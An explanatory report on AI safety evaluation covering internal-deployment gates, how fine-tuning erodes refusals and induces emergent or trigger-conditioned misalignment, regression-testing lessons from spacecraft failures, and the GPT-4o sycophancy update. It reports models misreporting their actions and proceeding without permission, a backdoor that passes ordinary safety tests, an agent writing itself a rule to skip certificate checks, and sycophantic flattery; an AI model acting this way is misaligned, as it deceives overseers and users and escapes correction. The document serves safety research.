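OpenAI considers moving a model from research to internal deployment a major change in risk, because the model can then act directly on the systems the company uses to build and run its products. But research is also risky, because models at that stage have not completed the safety training and reviews they need for release, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Researchers also use larger set-ups than the public does. In one, 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

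Soon after the September pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had found problems in internal testing. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often pushed ahead without asking permission. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop a model before release, but not how strict the company is about giving models to its own staff.

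Outsiders may be able to help judge that. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models during training and internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining whether training has encouraged models to subvert their safeguards. The team will also look for such attempts during internal use.

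Critics think the assessors' access is too limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Employees can point out problems that an outsider would not think to look for. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more of its staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

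### What an early gate costs

Early checks take money, time and computing power. OpenAI describes the "great cost and delays" of securing its research systems after July, and estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. In August, many Astra training and evaluation jobs had yet to move to the more secure systems. The company moved its safety and alignment work first, so the delays had evidently affected that work too.

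A company that slows down alone may also lose ground to a less careful competitor. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI has proposed common standards to reduce this disadvantage. Anthropic has also postponed work, delaying the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

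The burden depends on how long the check lasts. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview 42 days after staff got the first version. A one-day check is short compared with that period of internal use, but a two-week check would have lasted a third as long.

Keeping a model from staff also delays their discoveries about it. If Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to the small test group for six weeks and then given it to outside partners, those partners might have been the first to see some of its faults.

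A company can reduce this problem by introducing a model internally in stages, as it would for a public release. Staff could first use the model on copies of real projects, without giving it access to the internet or important systems, and grant it more tools and permissions later. The early stages would still miss faults that appear only when the model has the permissions that make it dangerous.

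### Evidence about where the first gate belongs

Developers could learn a lot from a shared record of serious incidents. For each incident, they would report whether it began in training, testing or internal use, when a check could first have revealed the problem, who was exposed and when someone noticed. If most harm to outsiders began in training or testing, the first gate should check how well those environments are isolated. If nearly all of it began after staff got wide access, a check like Anthropic's would deserve more time and money. But a company that monitors its training poorly will notice fewer incidents there, so developers would also have to report how much of each stage they monitored.

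Anthropic could also test its 24-hour check on the first version of Mythos Preview, if it has kept a copy. New testers could spend a day, a week and a month with that version to see how many of the faults that emerged during internal use they find. The testers should not know about the faults beforehand, so Anthropic would have to rely mainly on incidents it hasn't published. If the testers found most of the faults within a week, a longer check would be worth the delay. If they missed most of them even after a month, Anthropic would have good reason to rely more on gradual, monitored use.

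Comparisons between tests and real use would help too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often try to guess what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what people usually fear from evaluation awareness. The models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. If this holds for agents inside a company, an early test could help the developer choose the safest version for its staff, even if the test misjudges how often that version will misbehave.

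Much of the evidence may never become public. As of July 2026, California's SB 53 was the only US state AI safety law of its kind in force, according to Transformer. It requires the largest developers to report regularly to the state on the risks of using their models internally, but they can file these reports privately, and the law sets no minimum standard for their safety practices. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Mackenzie Arnold, whom Transformer quotes, pointed out that the break-in at Hugging Face would apparently not have counted as a reportable incident under any of the three.

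## Do safety results survive fine-tuning?

A model can change after it passes its safety tests. Customers fine-tune it to summarise calls or query their databases, and the developer fine-tunes it again for the next update. They usually want to change one skill and tend to assume that everything else, including the model's refusals, will stay as it was during testing.

Nothing in the usual training procedure ensures this. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects questions with the desired answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. The training lowers the sum

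loss = −Σ ln p(answer | question)

over all the new examples, where p is the probability that the model gives the desired answer. A request for help with a bomb doesn't affect this sum unless someone has put it in the data. But the model uses the same weights for the new questions and for the bomb request, so changing them for one can change the other.

### Harmful and harmless training data

The first widely cited measurements came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which the companies had trained to refuse dangerous requests. To test the models, they wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, based on the companies' lists of forbidden uses. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers calculated the share that got a 5.

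Before fine-tuning, that share was 1.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.3 per cent for Llama-2. After training on ten harmful examples, it rose to 88.8 and 50.0 per cent, and after 100 examples to 91.8 and 80.0 per cent. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had not just memorised a few bad answers.

Screening the fine-tuning data did not solve the problem. GPT-4 caught all 100 harmful examples, but the researchers also wrote ten examples with no harmful content that taught the model to put obedience first. No screening tool they tried flagged any of these ten, and fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers from 0 to 87.3 per cent.

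Harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent and Llama-2's from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. A second collection, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect. Safety consistently declined more in some categories, such as malware and fraud, than in others, so checking only one or two categories could miss much of the damage.

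Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose matters more for deciding when to test than fine-tuning meant to remove a model's refusals. People who remove refusals on purpose know what they have done, but a company that fine-tunes a model as a homework helper has no reason to suspect that the refusals have weakened, and may never test them again.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Safety involves more than refusing dangerous requests. In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning could also make a model suggest harmful ideas that nobody had asked for. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a later version of that work, appeared in *Nature*.

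Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But its answers in conversations unrelated to programming also included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. On a set of eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. For GPT-4.1, a newer model, the figure was about 50 per cent, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

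Several control conditions help to narrow down the cause:

| Fine-tuning data | Broad misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | Yes |
| Secure code for the same kind of task | No |
| The same insecure code, which the user had asked for, for example for teaching | No, on the standard questions |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No, though the model then complied with such requests |

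The third row suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code. The last row shows why a refusal test is not enough. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they could have passed a test like the one from 2023 while giving terrible advice in response to innocent questions.

Betley and colleagues also tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten training steps. If the bad behaviour had appeared only after the model had learned the coding skill, a trainer could have stopped in between. They concluded that stopping early would not be a simple remedy.

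### Adding safety during pretraining

Developers usually teach refusals in post-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced safety material earlier and checked whether its effects survived fine-tuning. They pretrained small models, with 1.7 billion weights, on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The safety material consisted of harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in some versions, tags marking unsafe content. One model got this material from the start, two others got it after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, and a fourth was pretrained only on safe texts.

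The researchers measured safety after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. With ordinary text generation, the versions that got the material after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining were the safest when pretraining ended, and the version that had seen only safe texts was the least safe. After the fine-tuning on mathematics, the safest version was the one that started getting the material at about 20 per cent.

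The versions differed most clearly after the mathematics training, so a developer who compared them only before it would have learned less about which to choose. The best choice also depended on how the model generated its answers. Adding the safety material from the start worked best with a method that discards drafts likely to lead to an "unsafe" tag.

Versions that started earlier were also trained on more safety material, which makes the effect of timing harder to isolate. But more material did not consistently make a model safer, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. It is also unclear whether the result holds for larger models or other kinds of fine-tuning.

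### Why refusals are easy to lose

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues reported even larger safety losses from fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned models from several families on only 100 harmless examples. Models that had answered almost none of the harmful test requests then answered up to 85.7 per cent of them. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent, so a company that checked only whether the model still did its job would have noticed little change.

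One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, start from the fact that a model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before. The chance of a harmful answer is therefore roughly

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful start) × P(harmful rest, given that start)

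Suppose these two chances are 0.8 and 0.9 before safety training, so their product is 0.72. If training cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the product falls to 0.0009, and the model looks very safe. But if later fine-tuning teaches the model to begin every answer helpfully and raises the first chance to 0.3, the product becomes 0.27. If safety training had also cut the second chance to 0.05, the product after fine-tuning would have been 0.015.

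The researchers tested this explanation in several ways:

- They compared safety-trained models with the untrained originals, word by word, on harmful answers. The two differed most in the first few tokens.
- They made untrained models begin their answers with a refusal. With "I apologize, but I cannot" as the opening, harmful answers from the untrained Llama-2 fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent.
- They gave the safety-trained models the first words of a harmful answer. Harmful answers rose from almost none to over half.
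- They followed Llama-2 as it trained on 100 harmful examples. The first few tokens changed most, and after six updates to the weights the model answered 87.9 per cent of harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning destroys a model's refusal or only overrides it. At each layer, they compared the model's scores for the most likely refusal word and the most likely compliance word. The model refuses if the refusal score is higher at the last layer. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. This suggests that fine-tuning overrode the refusal without destroying it.

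To check that the late layers cause this, the researchers copied the internal state at one layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, and vice versa. The last layer had the largest effect on whether the model refused. It had also become much more fragile. The researchers measured how strongly the model's preferred response reacts to a small change in the weights in the most sensitive direction. In one part of the last layer, this sensitivity grew 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers.

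Other researchers had blamed the loss of safety during fine-tuning on a few unusual training examples that pull the weights in a direction that reduces safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing examples that pull strongly in that direction, examples that pull weakly, and examples chosen at random. All three sets did comparable damage, so removing the unusual examples would not have protected the model.

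Emergent misalignment probably has a different mechanism, since the affected models often still refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues review work that points to internal features shared by several kinds of bad behaviour. One group found a feature that it described as a toxic persona. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active in unrelated conversations. Suppressing such features substantially reduced the misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the features contribute to the misbehaviour, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code strengthens a toxic persona.

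### Passing the old tests and failing elsewhere

Repeating the old safety tests after fine-tuning is an obvious precaution, and it would have caught most but not all of the failures described so far. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed how someone could evade such a check. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with three specific words. On the ordinary test, 4.2 per cent of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 63.3 per cent when the three words were added.

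Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the same thing can happen by accident. One of their datasets consisted of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other dishes were safe. After training on a mixture with 20 per cent fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Its answers were also fine when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

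The researchers then tried common remedies for emergent misalignment, either mixing the insecure code with harmless conversations or training on harmless conversations afterwards. They also reanalysed the version in which users ask for insecure code as teaching material. Each time, they asked the model the standard questions both in the usual way and in a form that resembled the training data, such as requesting the answer as Python code.

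| Model and fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, usual form | Misaligned answers, form like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversations | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code as teaching material | Near 0 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | Near 0 | 0.41% |

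Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to either form of the questions. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost none, even when the questions resembled the training data. The misaligned behaviour therefore came from training on insecure code, and the wording of the questions only triggered it.

The remedies still did some good. In the last row, 10,000 harmless conversations left very little misbehaviour, though it was concentrated in two of the eight questions. But mixing in harmless data improved the test results much more than it improved the model, and running the usual questions a thousand more times wouldn't have revealed the problem.

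Dubiński and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its own models. The trainer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns the behaviour as a response to the instruction rather than as its normal way of acting. In one experiment, the training data described Adolf Hitler without naming him, and the instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With no instruction at test time, most versions of the model rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. But some of those versions often did when told never to adopt an unexpected character, because that instruction shared enough words with the original to set off the behaviour.

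### Good answers in the wrong place

In all these cases of misalignment, the training data contained something bad that a careful reader might have spotted. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, instead trained four small open models from the Llama and Qwen families on 1,000 examples that were right in their own context. For example, farmers often select animals by sex, and scientists should keep their research data. They then asked the models about hiring people, or about the private data of an app's users.

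| Test subject | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of women and men | 0.6 to 3.4% | 29.2 to 51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2 to 2.4% | 11.9 to 31.2% |
| Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3 to 6.9% | 17.0 to 18.3% |
| Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9 to 25.8% | 27.2 to 31.4% |

The questions Betley and colleagues had used to find emergent misalignment almost never revealed this, and no model gave more than 2 per cent misaligned answers to them. Two other general sets of questions showed small changes at most.

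The researchers had a language model write the examples so that the training and test questions resembled each other. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so the percentages don't show how often this happens to ordinary customers. But the researchers also found the effect with Dolly, which nobody had designed to produce it.

They think this happens because the model represents the two kinds of question in similar ways, so training that shifts one also shifts the other. They confirmed this by moving a question's internal representation in the direction of the shift, which triggered the bad behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap between training and test questions in emergent misalignment. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help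 predict how misaligned the answer would be afterwards. If that holds more widely, testers could use this activity to choose which questions to ask after a change, since reading the training data isn't enough.

### Fine-tuning that left refusals intact

Not all fine-tuning damages safety. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 and Google's Gemma on three ordinary tasks and on 100 harmful examples, once in the standard way and once with a method meant to protect the refusals. The figures are the shares of the 330 harmful requests that the models answered:

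| Model and training data | Before | After standard fine-tuning | After protected fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, summaries of chats | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Llama-2, database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Llama-2, school mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemma, summaries of chats | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma, database queries | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemma, school mathematics | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
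| Llama-2, harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Gemma, harmful examples | 1.8% | 81.6% | 1.9% |

Gemma barely changed after fine-tuning on the ordinary tasks. Its largest increase, from 1.8 to 2.9 per cent, was three or four more requests out of 330. Llama-2 also held up well after fine-tuning on mathematics. This is a reason for caution about Sam and colleagues' results, because mathematics may be one of the milder cases and it was the only fine-tuning task they tested.

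Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 and Gemma were indistinguishable by their refusals. After the same training on summaries, Llama-2 answered about 12 times as many harmful requests as Gemma. So a refusal test shows whether a model refuses now, but it is almost no help in predicting how well those refusals will survive fine-tuning.

The protected method limits how far fine-tuning can change the probabilities of the first five tokens. It worked well even against the harmful examples and reduced performance only slightly on most tasks, although Llama-2 then solved 37.4 per cent of the mathematics problems instead of 41.7. A company can impose such a limit on customers who fine-tune models on its servers, but not on people who have downloaded the weights, because they choose their own training method.

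Other protections work to different degrees:

- **Safety examples in the training data.** Adding 100 of them to 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. Adding 500 to Alpaca reduced them only from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, and adding 1,000 did no better.
- **Safety examples afterwards.** Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few examples, which fits their finding that the refusal signal is still there.
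- **Gentler training.** Guo and colleagues tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and ASAM, which looks for solutions that small changes don't upset. Both helped after small amounts of fine-tuning and less after larger amounts.
- **Deeper refusals.** In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. When they supplied the first five tokens of such an answer, the model completed it 2.8 per cent of the time instead of 42.1. It also kept its refusals better during harmless fine-tuning, but harmful examples could still remove them.

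Refusal training can probably be made to affect even more of a model's answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains in stages and suppressed unsafe words about three times as strongly in total as a standard method, including far into the answer. If the first-words explanation is right, this should help refusals survive later fine-tuning.

General safety examples did not fix the confusion between contexts. Bakman and colleagues added up to 4,000, four times the number of fine-tuning examples, and misaligned answers about privacy stayed common. Examples about privacy did work, but a trainer has to know in advance that privacy is the problem. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead propose certified limits on how far an update may move the weights.

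### Which results carry over

Test results showing that a model refuses harmful requests don't survive training on harmful examples, unless the company controlling the training protects the refusals. Anyone who publishes a model's weights should therefore assume that some users will have a version without refusals. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusals may be nearly intact or mostly gone, depending on the model, the data and the training method.

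Before release, a developer can check how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning by fine-tuning copies on several common kinds of data and testing each copy. This would have shown a difference between Llama-2 and Gemma that no test of the original models could. These tests would not cover every customer's data, so customers still need to test their own fine-tuned models, with questions that resemble both the fine-tuning data and the intended use.

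Findings about capability probably survive fine-tuning better than findings about refusals. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on a little harmless data removed far more of the refusals than of the knowledge. If a developer has tested a version without refusals, as Anthropic did for biological and chemical weapons, losing the refusals later doesn't make that result out of date. Training that adds dangerous knowledge would make it out of date, but none of these experiments measured the effect of such training.

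Bad results can also go out of date. In Bakman and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B gave misaligned answers to 20.9 per cent of the questions about physical safety before fine-tuning and 10.4 per cent after training on the privacy examples. Fine-tuning can reduce a fault it wasn't meant to address, though developers can hardly count on this.

Fine-tuning a model doesn't change a separate filter that checks its answers. But the filter may have to check kinds of answers that were too rare to matter before, and it gives no protection if a user downloads the model and runs it without the filter.

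Much of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and fairly small open models, which are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may have deeper refusals. They may also learn more from a narrow set of examples, as GPT-4.1 did compared with GPT-4o. The experiments mostly count bad answers to single questions, so they reveal little about an agent that works for hours with access to other systems. Most also use supervised fine-tuning, although developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

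Researchers know even less about long series of updates. Most of the experiments fine-tune a model once or twice, but a product may go through dozens of updates, each too small to cause alarm. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on AI systems that keep changing themselves, and treats whether safety requirements survive longer series of updates as an open question. It also points out that checks for lost skills protect only the skills they test.

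There is also no good estimate of how often ordinary customers damage a model's safety without noticing. A company that fine-tunes models for others could measure this by testing a random sample of its customers' models, with their permission, before and after fine-tuning. The tests would need to include questions that resemble each customer's data, because standard questions would miss failures like those in the fishing and privacy experiments.

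## Deciding what to test again after a change

Some safety tests take weeks, so if a developer repeats every test after an update, the next update may arrive before they finish. Someone therefore has to decide which old results still apply.

On a strict view, no earlier test results hold after a change, because any change makes a new system with no test record. Small edits to software can have large effects, and maintenance introduced the defect in most of the software-related medical device recalls of the 1990s. On a more permissive view, engineers can keep an old result if they have good reason to think the change did not affect it. Few people would repeat a car's crash tests because the maker had replaced the radio. The strict view can also discourage repairs, because correcting a small safety fault would require as much testing as a new product.

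Discarding a program's test record after a correction can be less cautious than keeping it, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out, citing work by Littlewood and Wright. Suppose a shutdown program must have a 99 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. If testers begin by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, they need 4,602 successful demands in a row. Now suppose the program fails on the 1,000th demand and a programmer corrects the fault. Testers who discard the record need another 4,602 successes. If they keep the record, including the failure, and assume that the correction changed nothing, the same formula requires about 8,200 more. Discarding the record becomes the more demanding choice if the failure comes after about 4,600 successes. Keeping the record is cautious only if the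 correction did not make the program worse.

### From a list of changes to a list of tests

Engineers usually choose the tests to repeat in four steps:

1. **Configuration control.** They record the exact version of every part and setting, and allow no change outside that record. Otherwise nobody knows which system the old tests examined.
2. **Change impact analysis.** For each change, they trace which other parts depend on it, which safety-relevant properties depend on those parts, and which assumptions behind the old tests may no longer hold.
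3. **Selection of regression tests.** They repeat the tests of every property that the change could affect. They can also repeat a few tests of the most serious dangers regardless, in case the analysis is wrong, and add new tests for anything the change makes possible.
4. **Comparison.** They compare the new results with the old ones and write down why they left out the other tests.

The builders of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, chose well what to test again after they discovered late in the project that a hard coating was cracking small glass diodes. Three electronics boxes contained 955 diodes that might be affected. Engineers worked out what effect each failure would have, replaced ten cracked diodes and redid the coating on 168 others. They then shook each box along one axis, put it through two cycles of heat and cold, and ran a full functional test of the reassembled lander.

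Changed settings need retesting just as changed parts do. The lander was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if it got no commands for 24 hours. But the timer restarted whenever the lander woke from sleep, and on Mars it would never stay awake for 24 hours, so the timer could never run out. The timer had caused no trouble on the way to Mars, and nobody had tested it with the surface settings. CrowdStrike's 2024 crash also followed a new data file, although the program had not changed.

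Engineers can also reuse a part that is already qualified or has a good service record. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) discusses using such a product in a different environment from the one it was developed for. Its record then supports the new use only as far as the two environments are alike.

### Ariane 5 and the software that had not changed

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

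Part of this software aligned the units before launch and had no use afterwards. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that ground staff could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need it. The board presumed the makers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

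The alignment program converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit shut down a fraction of a second later. The main computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

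Programmers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that might cause it but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They believed that physical limits or a large safety margin kept the other three in range. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4. But the board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against a trajectory, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

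Testers could have caught the error by putting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals from an Ariane 5 flight, or by including the real units in the simulations of the whole flight, as the project team had planned. In 1992 the team decided to use software stand-ins instead, partly because it considered the units already qualified and partly because the test signals would not be precise enough. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

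A change impact analysis limited to edits to this software would have left almost nothing to test again, because the important change was in the rocket. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that the software worked at Ariane 4's speeds. To reuse that evidence, someone had to write down the speed limit it depended on and compare it with the new rocket's speed. The board therefore recommended listing every hidden assumption in the flight software and checking it against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also recommended giving the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code.

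### The test that Mars Polar Lander's engineers did not repeat

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the engines probably shut down too early. The investigators had little doubt about this, but they could not prove it because the lander sent no data during its descent.

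Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor for detecting the ground, which the software read 100 times a second. Two positive readings in a row counted as a landing. The engines then had to stop within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over. But when the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, the jolt usually produced a false signal that averaged between 5 and 33 milliseconds in different tests. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more gave two positive readings, which the software recorded as a landing and did not clear. At 40 metres, when the software could first act on the sensors, this record would have shut down the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour.

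On 4 June 1998, testers unfolded the legs with the landing software running and saw no false signal. Technicians then pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, and the software did not register that either. The sensors were connected wrongly because of a mistake in a wiring drawing. The technicians rewired them and pushed on the footpads again, and this time the software detected a landing, but nobody repeated the unfolding test.

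The second push showed that the rewired sensors worked, but it did not test what happened when the legs unfolded. The faulty wiring had kept the testers from seeing the sensors' signals during the earlier unfolding, so the engineers had no valid unfolding result to carry over. JPL thought that repeating the unfolding test might have revealed the error. An engineer accidentally found the error on a similar lander by pressing a landing-simulation button too early in a test. Engineers later unfolded that lander's legs twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and both times at least one leg gave a signal long enough to stop the engines.

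Before the landing, a team of JPL specialists listed this failure as a possibility, but the contractor's description of the software's design and testing reassured them. Before anyone relies on old tests, someone needs to check that those tests took place as described and could have revealed the fault.

JPL concluded that engineers must repeat a test if any hardware or software involved in it changes. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) recommends repeating the test unless they have a clear rationale for not doing so. JPL's rule is simpler to enforce, but someone still has to work out which tests involve the changed part. Every test of a large AI model uses the same weights, so JPL's rule would require repeating all of them after each round of fine-tuning.

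### What doubt about a change costs

Suppose a system has passed 1,000 tests without a failure, so that its failure rate is probably no more than 0.3 per cent. The developer then changes something and is 95 per cent sure that this result still applies. If it doesn't, the failure rate may be as high as 20 per cent. Taking the worst figure in each case, the expected rate is

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.285% + 1% ≈ 1.3%

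More than three-quarters of the expected rate comes from doubt about whether the earlier test result still applies after the change. If the developer had run ten times as many tests before the change, the expected rate would still be about 1 per cent. But raising the confidence that the result still applies from 95 to 99 per cent would reduce it to 0.5 per cent.

A few new tests can help even more. A system that fails 20 per cent of the time has only about a 1 per cent chance of passing 20 tests in a row. If the changed system passes all 20, the probability that the change did this much damage falls from 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, and the expected failure rate falls to about 0.3 per cent. Short regression tests can therefore detect large changes with little effort, but they often miss small ones. A system with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass the same 20 tests about four times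 out of five. The tests also miss damage that appears only with inputs they leave out, as happened in some of the fine-tuning experiments.

### Changes that involve no training

An AI product can behave differently even when nobody has trained the model further. These are some of the usual causes:

| Change | How it can affect safety |
|---|---|
| New system prompt | A general instruction to be helpful may make refusals less likely |
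| New tool | A model that could only describe an action can now carry it out |
| Memory or retrieved documents | Text from elsewhere can influence the answer |
| Compressed input | The model may no longer recognise a request as dangerous |
| Weights rounded to save space | Small errors in the weights can alter borderline decisions |
| More computing per answer | The model may complete a dangerous task that it failed before |

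These effects can be surprisingly large. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested methods that shorten a long input by turning it into a compact code for the model to read. With one method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 36.54 per cent of harmful requests, down from 96.15 per cent. With a different method, Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate fell less, from 97.44 to 85.9 per cent. The models still rarely refused harmless requests, so a company that tested only ordinary use would probably not have noticed the drop.

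Retrieved documents can weaken a model's refusals even if they are harmless. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), 81.8 per cent of the unsafe answers Llama-3-8B gave with retrieval came from safe documents. Screening the documents would therefore have prevented only a minority of these answers. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan (2026) tested five open models without documents and with three kinds of document, and found that good safeguards without retrieval did not guarantee good safeguards with it.

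Rounding the weights has less predictable effects. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that rounding them to 3 bits produced bias in 6 to 21 per cent of test items on which the models had previously shown none, and that standard measures of quality did not reveal this. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that rounding can also make a model refuse more often. Developers therefore can't assume that rounding always makes a model less safe, or that it leaves safety unchanged.

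Changes to an agent's instructions can also outlast their cause. Pu and colleagues let an AI system rewrite the instructions of the agent it managed. Some tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, and the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after further development on clean tasks. Configuration control for such a system has to cover its prompts and memories as well as its weights.

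### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and more recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each had looked beneficial by itself. Training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

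OpenAI did not rely on its tests of the separate changes. It evaluated the combined model before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | No obstacle to release |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
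| Specific test for sycophancy before release | None existed |

OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had not told its testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable figures. It released the update and later called this decision "the wrong call".

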